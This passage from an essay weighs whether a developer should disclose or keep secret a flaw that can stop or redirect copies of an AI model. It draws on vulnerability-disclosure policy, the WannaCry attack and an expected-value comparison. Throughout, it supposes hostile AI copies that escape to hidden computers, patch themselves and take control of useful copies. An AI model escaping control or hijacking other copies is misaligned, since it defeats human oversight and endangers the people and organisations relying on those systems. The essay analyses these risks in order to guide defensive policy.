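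People could also protect useful copies by patching them before attacking the hostile ones. But a patch sent to thousands of organisations is hard to keep secret, and a hostile copy that obtained it could work out which attack it was meant to block. People would have to risk either harming the useful copies or revealing the flaw to the hostile ones.

### Whether to keep a flaw secret

Governments already decide whether to report the flaws they find in ordinary software or keep them secret. In the United States, officials from several agencies make that decision under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A secret flaw is useful only while the targets' software remains unpatched, and the government's own citizens usually run the same software, so keeping the flaw secret leaves them vulnerable too.

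The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a strong argument for disclosure. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a method of breaking into Windows that researchers widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many computers did not have it. In May, a program using the method spread around the world, locked people's files and demanded payment. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The United States had apparently kept the flaw for its own use, and a rival was then able to exploit it without having to discover it.

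Someone could likewise steal knowledge of a flaw in an AI model or find the flaw independently, and an AI might find it before any person did. The finder could be a criminal who wants to stop a hospital's assistants, or a hostile AI that wants to take control of useful copies. The public test string could only make Claude stop, but a secret flaw that let someone redirect copies would be much more dangerous. Keeping such a flaw would also mean selling customers a product that somebody knew how to break.

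The argument for keeping a flaw secret is that disclosing it gives up the advantage at once. Hostile AI copies could read the announcement and install the patch within minutes, long before many businesses did. Disclosure also protects people less than it does with ordinary software. Retraining often blocks only the known form of an attack, and when a model's weights are public, nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Once copies have escaped to hidden computers, a secret flaw might be one of the few ways left to reach them.

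A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. Over a year, let p be the chance that people need the flaw, w the chance that it then works, and V the harm it would prevent. Let r be the chance that someone else finds and uses it first, and L the harm that would cause. If disclosure would remove the risk, keeping the flaw is worthwhile when:

p × w × V > r × L

If p is 1 percent, w is 10 percent, and r is 5.7 percent, the yearly rate at which outsiders found the secret software flaws in the RAND study, then keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile only if V is more than 57 times L. If L is a $10 billion disruption to business, V must exceed $570 billion, and preventing a permanent loss of human control would be worth far more than that. But if a criminal or a hostile AI could use the flaw to take over millions of capable copies, L might be nearly as large as V. Disclosure would then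 be much better, because the flaw is 57 times as likely to help someone else as to save the people who kept it secret.

This is a reason to keep flaws that only make copies stop and to disclose those that let an outsider redirect them. It also makes preparing for outages more valuable. Леви reports that the Zurich and St. Gallen researchers advise companies to check whether they could reverse an AI's decisions, replace it, or switch it off without halting essential work. A hospital that can manage for two days without its AI would lose less if a criminal used the flaw or if people had to use it themselves to stop the AI.

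A developer might avoid part of the dilemma by leaving the flaw in the weights and blocking it with a filter on its own servers. The filter would give some protection to customers who use the model through those servers, while copies that escaped with only the weights would still be vulnerable. It would also protect any hostile copies on the servers, but the developer could switch those off directly. This approach would fail if the escaping copies took the filter with them or learned what it blocked. The filter also wouldn't cover people who run the model on their own computers, who could not protect themselves from a flaw they had never heard of.
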